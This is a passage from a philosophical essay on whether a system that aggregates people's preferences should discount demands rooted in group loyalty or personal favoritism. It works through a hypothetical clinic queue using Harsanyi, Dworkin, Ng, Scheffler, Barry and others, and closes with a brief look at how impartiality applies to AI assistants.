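Even with equal weights, the utilities can include favoritism. Harsanyi builds his sum from personal preferences, which he says give extra weight to family and friends. Suppose each Hill resident counts her own gain in full and adds one hundredth of every other Hill resident's gain. She then values project A at $1 + 0.01 \times 59 = 1.59$, and Hill's total rises from 60 to 95.4. Project B stays at 80, so project A wins although its health benefits haven't changed.

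If Valley's residents are just as loyal, each values project B at $2 + 0.01 \times 39 \times 2 = 2.78$. Their total is 111.2, and project B wins again. The two loyalties seem to cancel, but they do so only while they are weak. If everyone counts a share $p$ of each neighbor's gain, the totals are

$$A = 60(1 + 59p), \qquad B = 80(1 + 39p)$$

Project A wins when $420p > 20$, that is, when $p$ is more than about 0.048. Both neighborhoods are equally loyal, but each Hill resident has 59 neighbors who add weight to her gain, while each Valley resident has only 39.

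| What people count | Project A | Project B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own gains only | 60 | 80 | B |
| Hill's residents add 1% of each neighbor's gain | 95.4 | 80 | A |
| Both neighborhoods add 1% | 95.4 | 111.2 | B |
| Both neighborhoods add 5% | 237 | 236 | A |
| All 100 residents count their own gain double | 120 | 160 | B |
| All 100 residents add 5% of everyone else's gain | 357 | 476 | B |

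When all 100 people say "me first" with equal force, the ranking doesn't change, because every gain is multiplied by the same amount. The effect would not cancel out if only Hill's residents doubled their own gains, which is why some procedures stop people from raising their own share. Goodwill toward the whole town also leaves the ranking unchanged. Group loyalty can change the ranking because the extra weight depends on the size of the group.

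The effect is worse for smaller minorities. If people cared about each neighbor's gain as much as their own, a gain in Hill would have 1.5 times the weight of an equal gain in Valley. In a town divided 95 to 5, a gain in the larger neighborhood would have 19 times the weight.

### Dworkin's objection to external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed leaving this extra weight out. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), as summarized in BLTC Research's *Preference*, he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. He would respect personal preferences but ignore external ones, partly to avoid double counting. For example, when only Hill is loyal, the sum includes each Hill resident's gain 1.59 times and each Valley resident's gain once.

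Dworkin developed his view while writing about race and university admissions. In a February 1976 article in The New York Review of Books, he discusses Sweatt, a Black applicant whom the University of Texas Law School rejected in 1945 under a state law that admitted only white students. Dworkin imagines an admissions committee with no prejudice of its own. It might still conclude that segregation served the general welfare, because law firms would lose business if they hired Black lawyers and alumni would give less to an integrated school. Similarly, a clinic designer who has no feelings about either neighborhood can pass on other people's favoritism by adding up everyone's stated preferences.

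The article also distinguishes equal treatment, which means getting the same share, from treatment as an equal, which means getting the same respect and concern. If a parent has two children with the same disease, one dying and the other only uncomfortable, flipping a coin for the last dose of medicine would not show them equal concern. Likewise, a Valley patient has no automatic right to as many appointments as a Hill patient, but the clinic should take her pain as seriously as equal pain in a Hill patient.

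A defender of counting all preferences could deny that this is double counting. Ana and her neighbor each want Ana to get well, which makes two preferences, and if the aim is to satisfy as much preference as possible, it would be a mistake to leave out the neighbor's. This reply refutes the claim that Dworkin has found an arithmetic error. But accepting it means giving up the idea that each person's gain should matter equally, since Ana's recovery would matter more if she had more friends.

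### Ng on multiple counting

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, avoids this reply by stating the argument in terms of well-being. Ng imagines a society of two people. The first cares only about his own welfare, $w_1$. The second also cares about his, so her utility is $u_2 = w_2 + 0.5w_1$. They can choose between two states:

| State | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Total welfare | Total utility |
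|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| $y$ | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

Adding utilities favors $y$, because the total includes the first person's welfare one and a half times. The second person would lose most of her welfare because she cares about him. Ng thinks the society should choose $x$. He compares the mistake to a law against parental neglect that valued children's welfare above their parents' when it only needed to weigh the two equally.

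The argument applies only to what Ng calls "concerning", caring about others in a way that doesn't affect one's own happiness. Economists have told Ng that this doesn't exist, because people who help others must be happier for doing so. In reply, he imagines that the Devil gives someone two seconds to press one of two buttons. One makes her slightly happier and sends everyone else to hell. The other sends everyone else somewhere pleasant. She will forget the choice immediately, so she can't feel guilty afterward. Ng expects that most people would give up the extra happiness.

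"Minding", by contrast, means feeling better or worse because of other people's fortunes. Ng would count those feelings. He says that if a lot decided which of two people had to die, and one had many loving relatives while the other had no close friends, most people would hope it spared the one whose death would cause more grief.

This distinction determines which project Ng would choose. If Hill's residents merely want their neighbors to do well, he would leave that desire out and choose project B. If they actually gain a hundredth of a unit of happiness from each neighbor's recovery, and Valley's residents feel nothing similar, he would count that happiness and choose project A. At the clinic, the same approach would put a popular patient ahead of a lonely one in equal pain. It would also count the real distress of a bigot who disliked seeing Valley's patients in the waiting room.

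Ng accepts that practical difficulties may require ignoring many external preferences, even when they affect people's welfare. A public clinic also has reason to ignore them because it exists to treat patients, not to please their friends. But grief seems relevant to other decisions, such as whether relatives may visit a dying patient.

### Whether loyalty belongs with malice

In his 1977 essay, Harsanyi defines people's true preferences as those they would have without false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotions. A Hill resident might want Hill first only because she believes that Valley's patients exaggerate their pain, and better information would change her mind. Harsanyi still finds some true preferences objectionable, and he would exclude all "clearly antisocial" ones, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

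Harsanyi argues that utilitarians care about satisfying people's preferences out of goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but his hostile preferences should not count. At the clinic, he would get his appointment on the same terms as everyone else, and the system would ignore his wish that Valley's patients suffer.

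Group loyalty isn't malicious in itself, since someone can want her neighbors to get well without wishing anyone harm. A queue makes loyalty hard to distinguish from malice because every appointment for Hill is one fewer for Valley. One way to tell them apart is to ask how she would feel if Valley received extra appointments without Hill losing any. She is loyal if she would be pleased or indifferent, but if she would object, her preference includes envy or ill will, and Harsanyi's exclusion applies to it.

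The reasons for setting aside malice and loyalty are therefore different. Malice deserves no sympathy, even when counting it wouldn't change the result. Loyalty does deserve sympathy, but the sum already includes the neighbors' interests, and adding loyalty would give them extra weight. A designer can tell loyal residents this without accusing them of anything. Some Valley residents may resent Hill because of the closed clinic, and resentment is on Harsanyi's list. Setting aside their wish to see Hill suffer should not mean ignoring the loss of their clinic.

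Goodin, who opposes counting a sadist's pleasure, describes two ways such exclusions might work. Output filters remove unacceptable results, and input filters keep certain preferences out of the calculation. Rights usually work as output filters. For example, the town could guarantee Valley two of the ten weekly appointments. Goodin objects that counting degrading preferences shows people disrespect even if a right later blocks the outcome. An output filter also leaves the remaining choices open to influence, so Hill's loyalty could still decide who gets the other eight appointments.

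Goodin prefers to justify input filters from within people's own preferences, a process he calls laundering. For instance, people may wish they didn't have some of their desires, or they may agree to give up meddlesome preferences if others do the same. But when both neighborhoods have group loyalties strong enough to change the result, Hill gains from them, so its residents have no selfish reason to agree to mutual restraint. They would agree if they didn't know where they lived, but then impartiality would justify the filter, not their actual preferences.

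People also launder their own preferences when they have to decide together. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers' votes on public works after a village meeting differed substantially from how they had said they would vote. Concern for the community became more important as they deliberated. This suggests asking for input after a discussion, although a meeting held only in Hill might strengthen concern for Hill alone.

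### What happens to altruism

Ng reports that by 1995 Harsanyi wanted to exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones. That sounds perverse, since it treats a wish to help strangers the same way as a wish to favor one's friends. A reader raised a similar objection with Dworkin, pointing out that welfare programs and charity depend on external preferences.

Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books in July 1976 that external preferences aren't bad in themselves, and that nobody could be a liberal without holding some. But he said a utilitarian argument should not rely on how popular they are. A welfare program may be justified because it meets people's needs or because fairness requires it. It is no less justified where most people oppose it, although it has less chance of becoming law.

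At the clinic, a resident who wants the sickest treated first can give reasons for that rule, and the designer can adopt it because those reasons are good. The sum doesn't need to include her concern for the sickest patients, because it already includes their pain. Leaving out altruism toward the whole town would not have changed the ranking of the two projects, as the last row of the earlier table shows.

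Some altruistic requests still need attention. If a man wants to give up his appointment because others are in more pain, that is partly a preference about what he gets, and the clinic should let him. The appointment should then go to whoever is next in line, because if he could hand it to a friend in Hill, the order would again depend on loyalty. An altruistic remark can also be evidence, as when a resident reports that the woman next door is in agony and can't use the online form.

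The argument from double counting holds only if everyone's interests are already in the sum. When someone's interests are missing, another person's external preference may be the only thing that gives them any weight. For example, *Collective Constitutional AI* took input only from US adults. If a participant in such an exercise asks the system to be careful with children, excluding her request as external would leave children with no weight. The designer should find another way to count children's interests before setting the request aside.

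### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Harsanyi's sum requires comparisons between people, and many economists have doubted that such comparisons mean anything. Ana can report that one of her pains is worse than another, but no instrument shows whether her 8 out of 10 feels like Ben's 8.

Harsanyi answers that people make these comparisons all the time. For example, a family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most. People make such comparisons by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes and background, and assuming that people's basic reactions are otherwise similar. Harsanyi admits nobody can test this assumption directly. But we rely on the same assumption when we believe other people have feelings, so he finds it illogical to accept it there and reject it when comparing how much two people enjoy a good meal.

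The clinic has to put somebody first, so refusing to compare wouldn't help it. Harsanyi's reply is convincing on that point, but it doesn't show that the comparisons will be accurate. He concedes that estimates may be quite wrong when people know little about each other. Project B wins only if each Valley resident gains more than 1.5 units, so if the estimate is 2 but the true gain is 1.5, the projects are actually tied. A designer who would never openly give Hill extra weight could achieve the same effect by underestimating Valley's gains, as with the medical records that made its patients seem less ill.

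### Sen and Weymark on what utility measures

The economist Amartya Sen accepted that Harsanyi's theorem adds up something but doubted that it was well-being. Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, recounts Sen's 1976 argument that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is not the right kind of measure for comparing people's welfare. This utility represents how someone ranks gambles, but it need not measure how much better off she is with one outcome than with another. Weymark formalized the argument in 1991.

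Suppose everyone in the town starts with zero well-being, the projects' benefits are units of well-being, and utility is the square root of well-being. Project A then produces 60 units of utility and project B produces $40 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 56.6, so project A now has the larger sum of utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that a utility curve of this shape leads to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. They agree with Sen that the theorem supports utilitarianism only with the further claim that utility rises in direct proportion to well-being. Even without that claim, they add, the theorem implies that if it is better for a person to avoid a double-or-nothing gamble with her own well-being, then a society should care more about benefits to people who are worse off.

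Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether well-being had a definite numerical scale to begin with. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with boxes. Everyone can see which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could refer to height, surface area or volume. If "twice as well off" is similarly unclear, Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise using people's choices between gambles. On this account, his dispute with Sen is largely about how to use a word.

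Greaves may be right about the word, but the town still has to decide how much 2 units for one person matter compared with 1 unit each for two. Utilitarians and prioritarians reach the same conclusion about discounting, however, because each applies one formula to everybody, and neither formula gives a Hill resident extra weight for having loyal neighbors.

### The separateness of persons

Rawls objected that utilitarianism fails to take the differences between persons seriously. A person may sensibly accept a painful treatment for the sake of her later health, but when a society imposes a loss on one person to benefit others, that person gets nothing in return. Sen and Williams similarly complain in their introduction that once a theory has recorded a person's utility, that person has no further direct role in it, and matters no more as an individual than a single gas tank does in a study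 of national fuel consumption.

If a clinic policy gives 99 residents 1 unit each and takes 90 units from one patient, the total gain is 9 units. Adding up gains and losses therefore favors the policy, even if nobody is disloyal or malicious. Someone who followed Harsanyi's reasoning and had an equal chance of being any of the 100 people would also accept it, because her expected gain would be 0.09 units, but the actual patient never agreed to that gamble.

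Harsanyi guards against such results mainly through rule utilitarianism, which judges general rules, instead of individual acts, by their total utility. He argues that a society will be better off with a network of rights and obligations that people must respect except in extreme emergencies. People would be afraid to live in a town where the clinic might sacrifice any patient, so a rule guaranteeing everyone basic care would probably produce more utility than deciding case by case.

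This is a plausible defense of a guarantee, but it makes the patient's protection depend on how the totals turn out. If residents never learned about the policy and so never worried about it, the argument would be weaker, although the patient would suffer just as much. Setting aside group loyalty doesn't solve this problem, since it only ensures that the sum includes the right interests. A town that shares Rawls's concern would need to limit how much harm to any one person a higher total can justify, perhaps by combining Goodin's two filters.

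Sen and Williams also object that utilitarianism, like Kantian ethics, neglects people's attachments. Harsanyi's view can allow a mother to care more about her own child and can count what their relationship adds to both their lives, but her attachment doesn't itself give the child a stronger claim on the clinic.

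## The objection from legitimate partiality

A mother may sit up all night with her own sick child while a sicker child lies awake across town. Few people would blame her, and many would think less of her if she felt no difference between the two. Defenders of partiality say that a discount on partial demands overlooks how much of ordinary morality works this way. Their objection runs as follows:

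1. It is sometimes right to favor oneself, or the people and groups one is connected with.
2. A system that discounts partial demands will discount some that express this rightful favoritism.
3. A system that weighs people's values should give full weight to whatever they rightly value.
4. So the discount distorts what people rightly value.

The second premise is true, but it covers fewer demands than it seems to. "Let parents stay with their children during appointments" makes room for favoritism, but it applies to every parent and passes a role swap. "Put my daughter first" fails the role swap because it would make the shared system adopt one parent's favoritism. The third premise is the most doubtful, since a mother may have reasons to help her daughter that a clinic doesn't share. To judge it, we need to know why partiality is right, the question philosophers have mostly argued about.

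### Saving one's wife

William Godwin came close to rejecting partiality altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) recounts his 1793 example of a fire that traps a chambermaid and Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands. Godwin would save the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were his own wife or mother. He asked what magic in the pronoun "my" could change the verdict.

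His opponents can avoid the pronoun by saying that all people have a special reason to save their own spouses, which names nobody and holds for everyone. Scheffler (2004), in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, agrees with the philosopher Joseph Raz that such reasons are compatible with any reasonable understanding of the universality of ethics.

Bernard Williams thought even this defense missed something. His essay "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976) discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. Some moral theorists would want him to think that she is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife. Williams replied that this gives the man "one thought too many", because his wife might hope that the first thought was enough.

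Williams based this on a more general view that some projects and attachments, which he called ground projects, are part of who a person is. Someone who gave them up because morality required it might have no reason left to be moral, or even to go on living.

If Williams is right, people shouldn't have to run a role swap before they act out of love. But residents in a public consultation, unlike rescuers, have time to think about the other patients, and doing so casts no doubt on their love for their families. Williams took his example from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought that a private rescuer may prefer a loved one. Fried also thought that someone with an official position at the scene, such as a ship's captain, may have to overlook personal ties, and the clinic system is more like the captain than the private rescuer.

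### A multiplier for one's own concerns

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, gives a rough measure of how far favoritism may go. He proposes an "agent-centred prerogative", which permits each person to give their own interests up to $M$ times as much weight as anyone else's. A person may do what she prefers, even when another act would have better results overall, provided that

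$$L_{\text{others}} \le M \times L_{\text{self}}$$

Here $L_{\text{others}}$ is the total net loss to other people if she does what she prefers instead of the better act, and $L_{\text{self}}$ is what she would lose by doing the better act. The condition must hold for every better act open to her.

Suppose $M$ is 3 and Ana has set aside Saturday to paint. She could drive a Valley patient to a hospital in the next town, which would lower her well-being by 4 units and raise his by 10. She may stay home, because 10 is less than $3 \times 4 = 12$. If the trip would raise his well-being by 15 units, she must drive. With $M$ at 1, she must drive in both cases, as utilitarianism requires. The higher $M$ is, the freer she is to do as she likes, and she may choose to drive whatever $M$ is. Scheffler calls the mathematical precision artificial, but he thinks ordinary morality relies on some rough weighting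 like this. He wants the weighting to leave room for personal relationships as well as for projects like Ana's painting.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan objects that this rule depends only on how much other people lose, and ignores whether the agent causes the loss. Most people think nobody has to spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Kagan argues that any $M$ large enough to let someone keep the money would also let him kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler answers that giving up money one already has usually hurts more than never getting it, and that an inheritance gained by murder is likely to bring horror, shame and prison. He acknowledges that this answer assumes the killer has normal feelings, so he also considers adding a ban on harming people to achieve ends that are not the best overall.

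Kagan's point matters for a queue because Ana takes Ben's place when she jumps it, whereas she fails to help a patient when she stays home to paint. Common-sense morality seems to combine a prerogative to favor oneself with a rule against harming others, so it allows her to paint but probably not to push Ben back.

The prerogative also gives the clinic no guidance about whom to treat. Suppose one appointment is left, and it is worth 3 units to Ana and 8 to Ben. With $M$ at 3, Ana could take it if the choice were hers, because 3 times her gain is 9, which is more than Ben's loss of 8. Ben could also take it if the choice were his. But Ana's permission to favor herself doesn't give anyone else, including the clinic, a duty to favor her. The clinic has no interests of its own to multiply, and multiplying both patients' gains by 3 would still leave Ben ahead.

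### Relationships and the people in them

A permission seems too weak to explain partiality within families, because parents have a duty to feed their children. Many philosophers therefore look for the source of partiality in relationships. Niko Kolodny argues that personal relationships have final value (they are valuable for their own sake), and that this grounds special obligations to the people in them. Scheffler makes the related argument that valuing a relationship involves seeing the other person's needs as a special source of reasons. On this account, someone who sees no more reason to visit his friend in the hospital than to visit a stranger doesn't really value the friendship, even if he claims to value it for its own sake.

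Keller (2013), in *Partiality*, thinks that theories based on projects or relationships misdescribe what it is like to act well toward someone close. A father sitting with his sick daughter is thinking about her, not about his project of being a father or the value of their relationship. Keller argues that the reasons for partiality come from the value of the individual person. The daughter is no more valuable than any other child, but her value gives people different reasons depending on their relationship to her. Keller calls the father's relationship with her an enabler, a background condition that explains why facts about her give *him* these reasons. Löschke (2014), in *Partiality, Agent-Relative Reasons, and the Individuals View*, objects that this account of agent-relative reasons is misleading.

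These theories differ about the resident who says "put Hill first". If projects justify partiality, someone who has devoted her life to improving Hill has a reason to favor even neighbors she has never met. But bigots have projects too, and Scheffler wants his prerogative to exclude some projects, such as that of a sadist who makes a living by torturing prisoners. A theory based on relationships covers only people with whom the resident has a relationship worth valuing, perhaps a dozen of Hill's other 59 residents. Keller's theory has the same limit, because it requires some relationship between the resident and a neighbor to enable her reasons for favoring that neighbor.

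On each of these theories, the reason belongs to the person who has the project or relationship, and the clinic system is not anyone's father or friend. Keller's theory fits an impartial clinic especially well because it starts from the idea that the daughter and the stranger have equal value.

### Fellow citizens

A demand on behalf of a whole neighborhood is closer to patriotism than to friendship. Most people accept some partiality toward such groups. Scheffler's lecture *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994) observes that common-sense morality gives people some responsibilities toward everybody and often much greater ones toward members of their own significant social groups. Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, lists colleagues, fellow union members, people in one's local community and fellow nationals among the people many of us think we may favor.

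The political philosopher David Miller (2005) defends partiality toward compatriots by setting three conditions that a group must meet. The relationship between its members must be valuable in itself, special obligations must be an integral part of it, and it must not be inherently unjust. Miller thinks nations qualify. People value their national identity for its own sake, and it helps them run a democracy and support a welfare state, which would be harder if they felt no special obligations to one another. But he holds that a nation may not violate the basic rights of foreigners, even to gain a large benefit for its own members.

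Thomas Hurka, in *The justification of national partiality*, compares nations with families, where partiality toward a spouse or children seems acceptable. He argues that the two are similar because their members share a history of doing good or suffering together. For example, a couple may have raised children and nursed each other through illness, and citizens may have built a public health service. Each citizen contributed less than each spouse did, and most of the citizens never met, so Hurka's argument supports a weaker partiality toward compatriots than toward a spouse.

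Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, doubts that shared nationality matters in itself. He points out that governments may do things to their own citizens that they may not do to foreigners, such as conscripting them, so being a compatriot doesn't always bring better treatment. He thinks special duties are general duties that people have divided among themselves. Everyone on a beach has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but if hundreds rushed in they would get in each other's way, so it is better to make a lifeguard responsible. Similarly, each state looks after its own citizens because this is an efficient way of protecting everybody. Where a state can't protect its people, or where refugees have no state to protect them, the duty returns to everyone else.

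On Goodin's view, favoritism is right only as part of a division of labor that also serves outsiders. If Hill and Valley each had an adequate clinic, each clinic could put its own neighborhood first. But the town now has one clinic for all 100 people, and that clinic is as responsible for Valley's patients as for Hill's. Goodin's theory would therefore support equal treatment, even if a Hill resident appealed to it.

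Hurka's and Miller's theories offer her more, but both have to answer what Scheffler calls the distributive objection. Suppose Hill's residents come to owe one another more than they owe outsiders. They already enjoy the benefits of a close community, and now they also have stronger claims on one another's help. Valley's patients lack those benefits, and their claims on 60 of the town's 100 people have become weaker. The objection is strongest where the favored group is already better off, as Hill may be.

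Davis suggests that group partiality can be limited in scope, because some relationships give people reasons to favor one another only in certain contexts or with certain goods. He argues that shared nationality is one such relationship, so someone can defend favoring compatriots in peacetime without having to defend it in war. A manager, for example, may reasonably offer her own team places on a training course before other departments, but it would be strange for her to want them treated before strangers in an emergency room. Loyalty to Hill might likewise justify spending Saturdays on Hill's playground without justifying a place at the front of a medical queue.

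### Telling loyalty from racial favoritism

A defense of group loyalty needs to explain why racial favoritism is different. The theories of Hurka, Goodin and Miller suggest three tests:

| Group | Have members done good or suffered together? | Does it help everyone if members look after their own? | Does the group depend on injustice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Usually | Mostly, though some families have little to give | Not usually |
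| Nation | Yes, through shared institutions | Yes, if every state has enough resources | Sometimes, when it excludes people by descent |
| Religion | Yes in a congregation, hardly at all in a world religion | Partly, through charity and mutual aid | Not usually |
| Race | Not as such, though members may have suffered together | No, since it leaves people's care to the wealth of their race | Yes, where it upholds a racial hierarchy |
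| Species | No | Only for species that can look after their own | Disputed |

A shared history explains a good deal, but not everything. Adoptive parents owe their baby special care on the first day, before they have any history together. Goodin's account handles this case better, because somebody has to be responsible for the baby and the parents have taken on the job.

Requiring a shared history is also not enough to rule out racial favoritism. White people as a race have never undertaken anything together, but the white residents of a segregated town may have built a school and a hospital for themselves. They would have a real history of cooperation, which included keeping their Black neighbors out. Hurka's test rules out their favoritism only if it counts that exclusion against the good they did. Miller's condition about injustice rules it out directly, but it needs an independent account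 of what is unjust.

Some partiality within a racial group is easier to defend. The law professor Randall Kennedy argued that feelings of racial kinship are largely irrational and sometimes immoral. The essay *On Racial Kinship* replies on behalf of African Americans who feel a special solidarity with one another. The tests suggest that such solidarity is easiest to justify as a response to what people have suffered and resisted together, where race mainly identifies who was affected. A claim for special treatment on those grounds depends on the wrong and its effects, as Valley's claim depends on its closed clinic.

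Nations are a mixed case. McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, lists what may bind a nation together, including a shared territory, language, religion, culture, political institutions and ethnic origin, and notes that no single item is essential. "Citizens first" can therefore mean favoring everyone who takes part in common institutions, or favoring people of a particular ancestry. Miller's argument about democracy and welfare supports only the first meaning. A designer who receives such a demand could ask whether it includes a naturalized citizen whose parents were born abroad.

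Religious groups raise a similar question about size. Members of a congregation who visit one another in the hospital have the kind of history Hurka describes, but two people on different continents who share a creed may have nothing else in common. Many believers would say the creed is enough, because God commands them to care for one another first. That justification does not depend on a shared history, and people outside the faith have no reason to accept it.

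These tests can sort better loyalties from worse ones, but they don't turn a good loyalty into a claim on a shared queue.

### Siding with one's own species

Humans as a species have no shared history of cooperation, yet most people give human interests priority. Bernard Williams, describing his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, said that many people treat "humanity" as an ethical idea, and that philosophers who call this outlook a prejudice like racism are projecting human attitudes onto the universe. He agreed that human beings have no special importance to the universe, but neither does anything else, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter. Human beings are important to other human beings, and Williams thought this needed no further justification.

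Williams tested the idea with a story about benevolent, fair-minded and wise aliens who arrive on Earth and conclude that the world would be better if they removed us. He said that the only question left at that point is which side you are on, and he thought that a human who accepted the aliens' reasoning and helped them would have forgotten something basic.

The philosopher Peter Singer replied that people have long used this question in wars and in racial or religious conflicts to make any doubt about one's own side look like treason. He said it divides the world into "us" and "them" and puts that division ahead of what is right. His best-known argument against favoring humans is that the ability to think can't be the reason for protecting all of them, because some humans with severe cognitive disabilities think no better than a pig, and that the ability to suffer would be a reason to protect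 the pig as well.

Williams would say that he was relying on species membership, not ability. T. M. Scanlon similarly writes that being "of human born" gives us a strong reason to grant someone the same status as other humans, whatever their capacities. But a racist can also rely on membership in a group. The philosopher Julian Savulescu raised this comparison and also objected that species membership is morally arbitrary. *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against both objections.

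Williams's critics don't need to judge from the point of view of the universe, which he is right to say nobody can do. The course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that "humans are not more important" is also a judgment made from a human point of view. People who object to factory farming do so as human beings, for reasons that other human beings can understand.

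Even if Williams is right, he has defended only a rule under which each species sides with its own. The aliens could accept that rule and carry on. Like "put each person's own group first", the rule would not help a system that served both sides decide between them. Animals are in a worse position than Valley's residents because they can't submit demands of their own, so letting opposing demands offset one another doesn't help them.

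### Barry's two levels

The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that much of the dispute about partiality came from confusing two kinds of impartiality. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he distinguished first-order impartiality, which means treating everyone alike in daily life, from second-order impartiality, which means living under rules that everyone could reasonably accept. A society can have the second without requiring the first. For example, parents in general can accept a rule that lets them spend their own time and money on their own children, because it gives each of them the same freedom, even though everyone who follows it is partial.

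Barry accepted the standard that common sense applies to "judges and bureaucrats acting in their official capacities", but complained that utilitarians extend it to the whole of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a professor with five children who is serving on a hiring committee. She may favor her own children over everyone else's when caring for them, but she must choose between job candidates on merit, and nobody would call her inconsistent for doing both. If one of her children applied for the job, her love for that child would be a reason to recuse herself.

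The main reply to the objection from legitimate partiality is that a system need not give full weight to everything people rightly value. Ana rightly cares more about her sister than about Ben. That gives her a reason to drive her sister to the clinic, sit with her and describe her symptoms to the nurse. It gives the clinic no reason to see her sister before Ben, because its job is to respond to everyone's needs. The clinic respects Ana's love by leaving her free to act on it and by counting her sister's pain in full.

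Baron (1991), in *Impartiality and friendship*, concludes that critics of impartiality often go wrong by ignoring the level at which its defenders recommend it. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, similarly holds that bad human biases are bad because they operate in the wrong context. For example, it is admirable for parents to favor their own child when the child is sick, but corrupt to do so when they serve on a hiring committee.

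Someone might object that this splits people in two. Scheffler considers a scheme that would require a person to be perfectly impartial half the time and let her do anything she liked the other half. He rejects it because it would destroy the unity of her personality. Barry's division is less damaging, since it depends on the role a person occupies and she can understand the reason for it. But the philosopher James Griffin observed that people can't enter and leave their attachments at will, and a Hill resident filling in the town's form may be unable to stop caring about Hill. A discount has an advantage here because she can write whatever she feels and the procedure supplies the impartiality. Under full counting, residents who restrained themselves would lose out, as in the weekly lottery.

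Barry's argument does not prove that every institution must be impartial toward everybody, because an impartial rule can create institutions that favor particular people. For example, such a rule might have every town run a clinic for its own residents or give every defendant a lawyer. Whether a system may be partial depends on its job, so an assistant that works for one person is a different case from a town clinic.

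The argument also depends on who can accept or reject the rules. Amartya Sen criticizes "closed" impartiality, which treats the members of one group fairly but never consults anyone outside it. A rule that all 100 residents could accept might still be unfair to people in the next village who have no clinic. Sen recommends "open" impartiality, which also considers outsiders' views, partly because a group that consults only itself may never notice prejudices that all its members share.

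According to *Liberty, neutrality, equity*, a review in Times Higher Education, Barry also allowed people to rely on their own controversial ideas of the good when they vote, but not when they design a constitution. The town's consultation could resemble either activity. If residents are choosing between a new waiting room and longer opening hours, Hill's residents may vote for whatever suits Hill, much as they would in an election. If they are deciding how to rank patients, they are setting the rules for how everyone's needs will count, and a demand to put one neighborhood first would build favoritism into those rules. Barry's distinction supports discounting demands about the ranking, but not everything residents say.

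### People who reject the impartial rule

Barry's reply assumes that people will accept impartial rules in public in return for freedom to be partial in private. Some people's deepest commitments don't allow that exchange. In the lecture "Is Patriotism a Virtue?" (1984), Alasdair MacIntyre considers two communities that need the same scarce resource. Impartial morality requires dividing the resource so that each person counts equally. Patriotism, as MacIntyre understands it, requires each side to pursue its own community's interests, by fighting if necessary. He presents these as rival moralities, so a patriot has no reason to let impartial morality settle the conflict between them.

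A Hill resident who thinks this way isn't careless or greedy when she says "put Hill first". She may agree that Valley's residents should struggle just as hard for Valley, but she rejects the idea that she should ask only for what she could accept from the other side. If the designer discounts her demand because it fails a role swap, he is applying a standard from his outlook, not hers. A believer who thinks that public institutions must put the faithful first could make the same complaint, and telling him that he may favor the faithful at home would not help.

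Liberal philosophers have given several answers. Thomas Nagel suggested that a person can reasonably hold a belief and still recognize that it is unreasonable to base public policy on it, because the belief looks open to question from the outside. Barry and Raz both asked why doubts that a person can see from the outside wouldn't also weaken the belief on the inside, and Nagel later expressed doubts about the argument. Barry argued instead that nobody is entitled to be certain about religious and similar matters, so nobody should build such a view into the basic rules. His critics answered that many believers are certain, and that skepticism about their certainty is just one more contested view. Barry replies that the issue is whether anyone could *reasonably* reject the skepticism. This is unlikely to reassure a devout person, since the whole dispute now depends on what counts as reasonable.

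John Rawls hoped that people with different outlooks would each find their own grounds for endorsing the same public principles. A Christian might support a fair queue because of the parable of the Good Samaritan, and a utilitarian because it relieves the most suffering. This often works, but not for someone whose outlook contains no such grounds. Barry didn't think a theory had to win over everyone. Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to demand that a theory of justice somehow force people to behave justly whatever they believe.

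The critics are right that a designer can't claim the discount is neutral. It rests on the view that each person's needs matter equally in the design of a public service, which some people deny. But full counting isn't neutral either, because a single queue has to follow some order and no order suits every worldview. In the earlier vote, full counting put Hill first, which leaves Valley's patriots no better off than the discount does and Valley's sick residents considerably worse off.

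If the clinic sets aside a Hill patriot's demand, she loses a say over how it treats other people, but it still prioritizes her and the neighbors she cares about by how much pain they are in. If the clinic follows her demand, a Valley patient loses an appointment. This difference favors discounting the demand, though it will not persuade someone who thinks being loyal matters more than being treated.

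A town can still do a good deal for people with strong commitments without changing the order of the queue. It can avoid scheduling appointments on a patient's Sabbath, let patients ask for a doctor of their own sex and give relatives a room to pray in. It can offer each of these to anyone who needs it, usually without taking an appointment away from another patient.

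## Whether the system serves one person, one group or everyone

Barry's distinction between private life and public office depends on the role a person occupies, and AI systems occupy different roles too. Suppose Ana tells her personal assistant to get her the best deal it can when it negotiates her salary. The assistant acts for her, so it should give her interests more weight than her employer's. If she typed the same words into the clinic's form with the same motive, the clinic would have good reason to set them aside, because its system acts for 100 people.

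In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and Keeling describe alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. They want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal". They count it as a failure if a system disproportionately favors the user at society's expense, or if it favors society at the user's expense, for instance by restricting the user too much for the sake of a collective goal.

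### The same request to three systems

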